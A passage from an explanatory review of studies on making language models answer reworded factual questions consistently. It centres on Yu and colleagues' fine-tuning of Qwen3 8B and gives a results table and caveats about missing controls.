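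These results can't show whether the gains carry over to other rewordings, because Gemini and Claude wrote the rewordings for both training and testing. It is also unclear how much the training contributed, because Choi tested the fine-tuned models with the prompt that asks for a paraphrase first and the original models with an ordinary prompt. The paraphrasing step may have helped by itself.

Yu and colleagues ran a better test of transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on Hallucination-R1's rewordings of SimpleQuestions items, paired with the correct answers, and tested it on rewordings by four different writers. Each writer reworded each question eight times, and Yu and colleagues removed the rewordings that changed the meaning. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model answered every remaining rewording correctly, before and after fine-tuning.

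| Writer of the test rewordings | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 3.8 → 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 6.1 → 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3 → 18.7 | 7.9 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8 → 19.1 | 9.2 → 12.9 |

The gains were about as large on rewordings by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 32B as on rewordings by the generator that supplied the training data. The model also made smaller gains on PopQA, which it had not trained on.

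The share of questions with at least one right answer fell at the same time. With DeepSeek-V3's rewordings of SimpleQuestions, it went from 42.0% to 36.0%, while the share with all answers right rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. The share with both right and wrong answers therefore fell from about 36% to 18%. The model became more consistent on questions it could already sometimes answer correctly, but it lost some correct answers it had reached by luck.

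Yu and colleagues do not describe a comparison model fine-tuned only on the original questions, so part of the gain may come from practice with short factual answers. This applies especially to PopQA, where an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. A model that had only learned the expected form of an answer would score higher there on every wording of a question.
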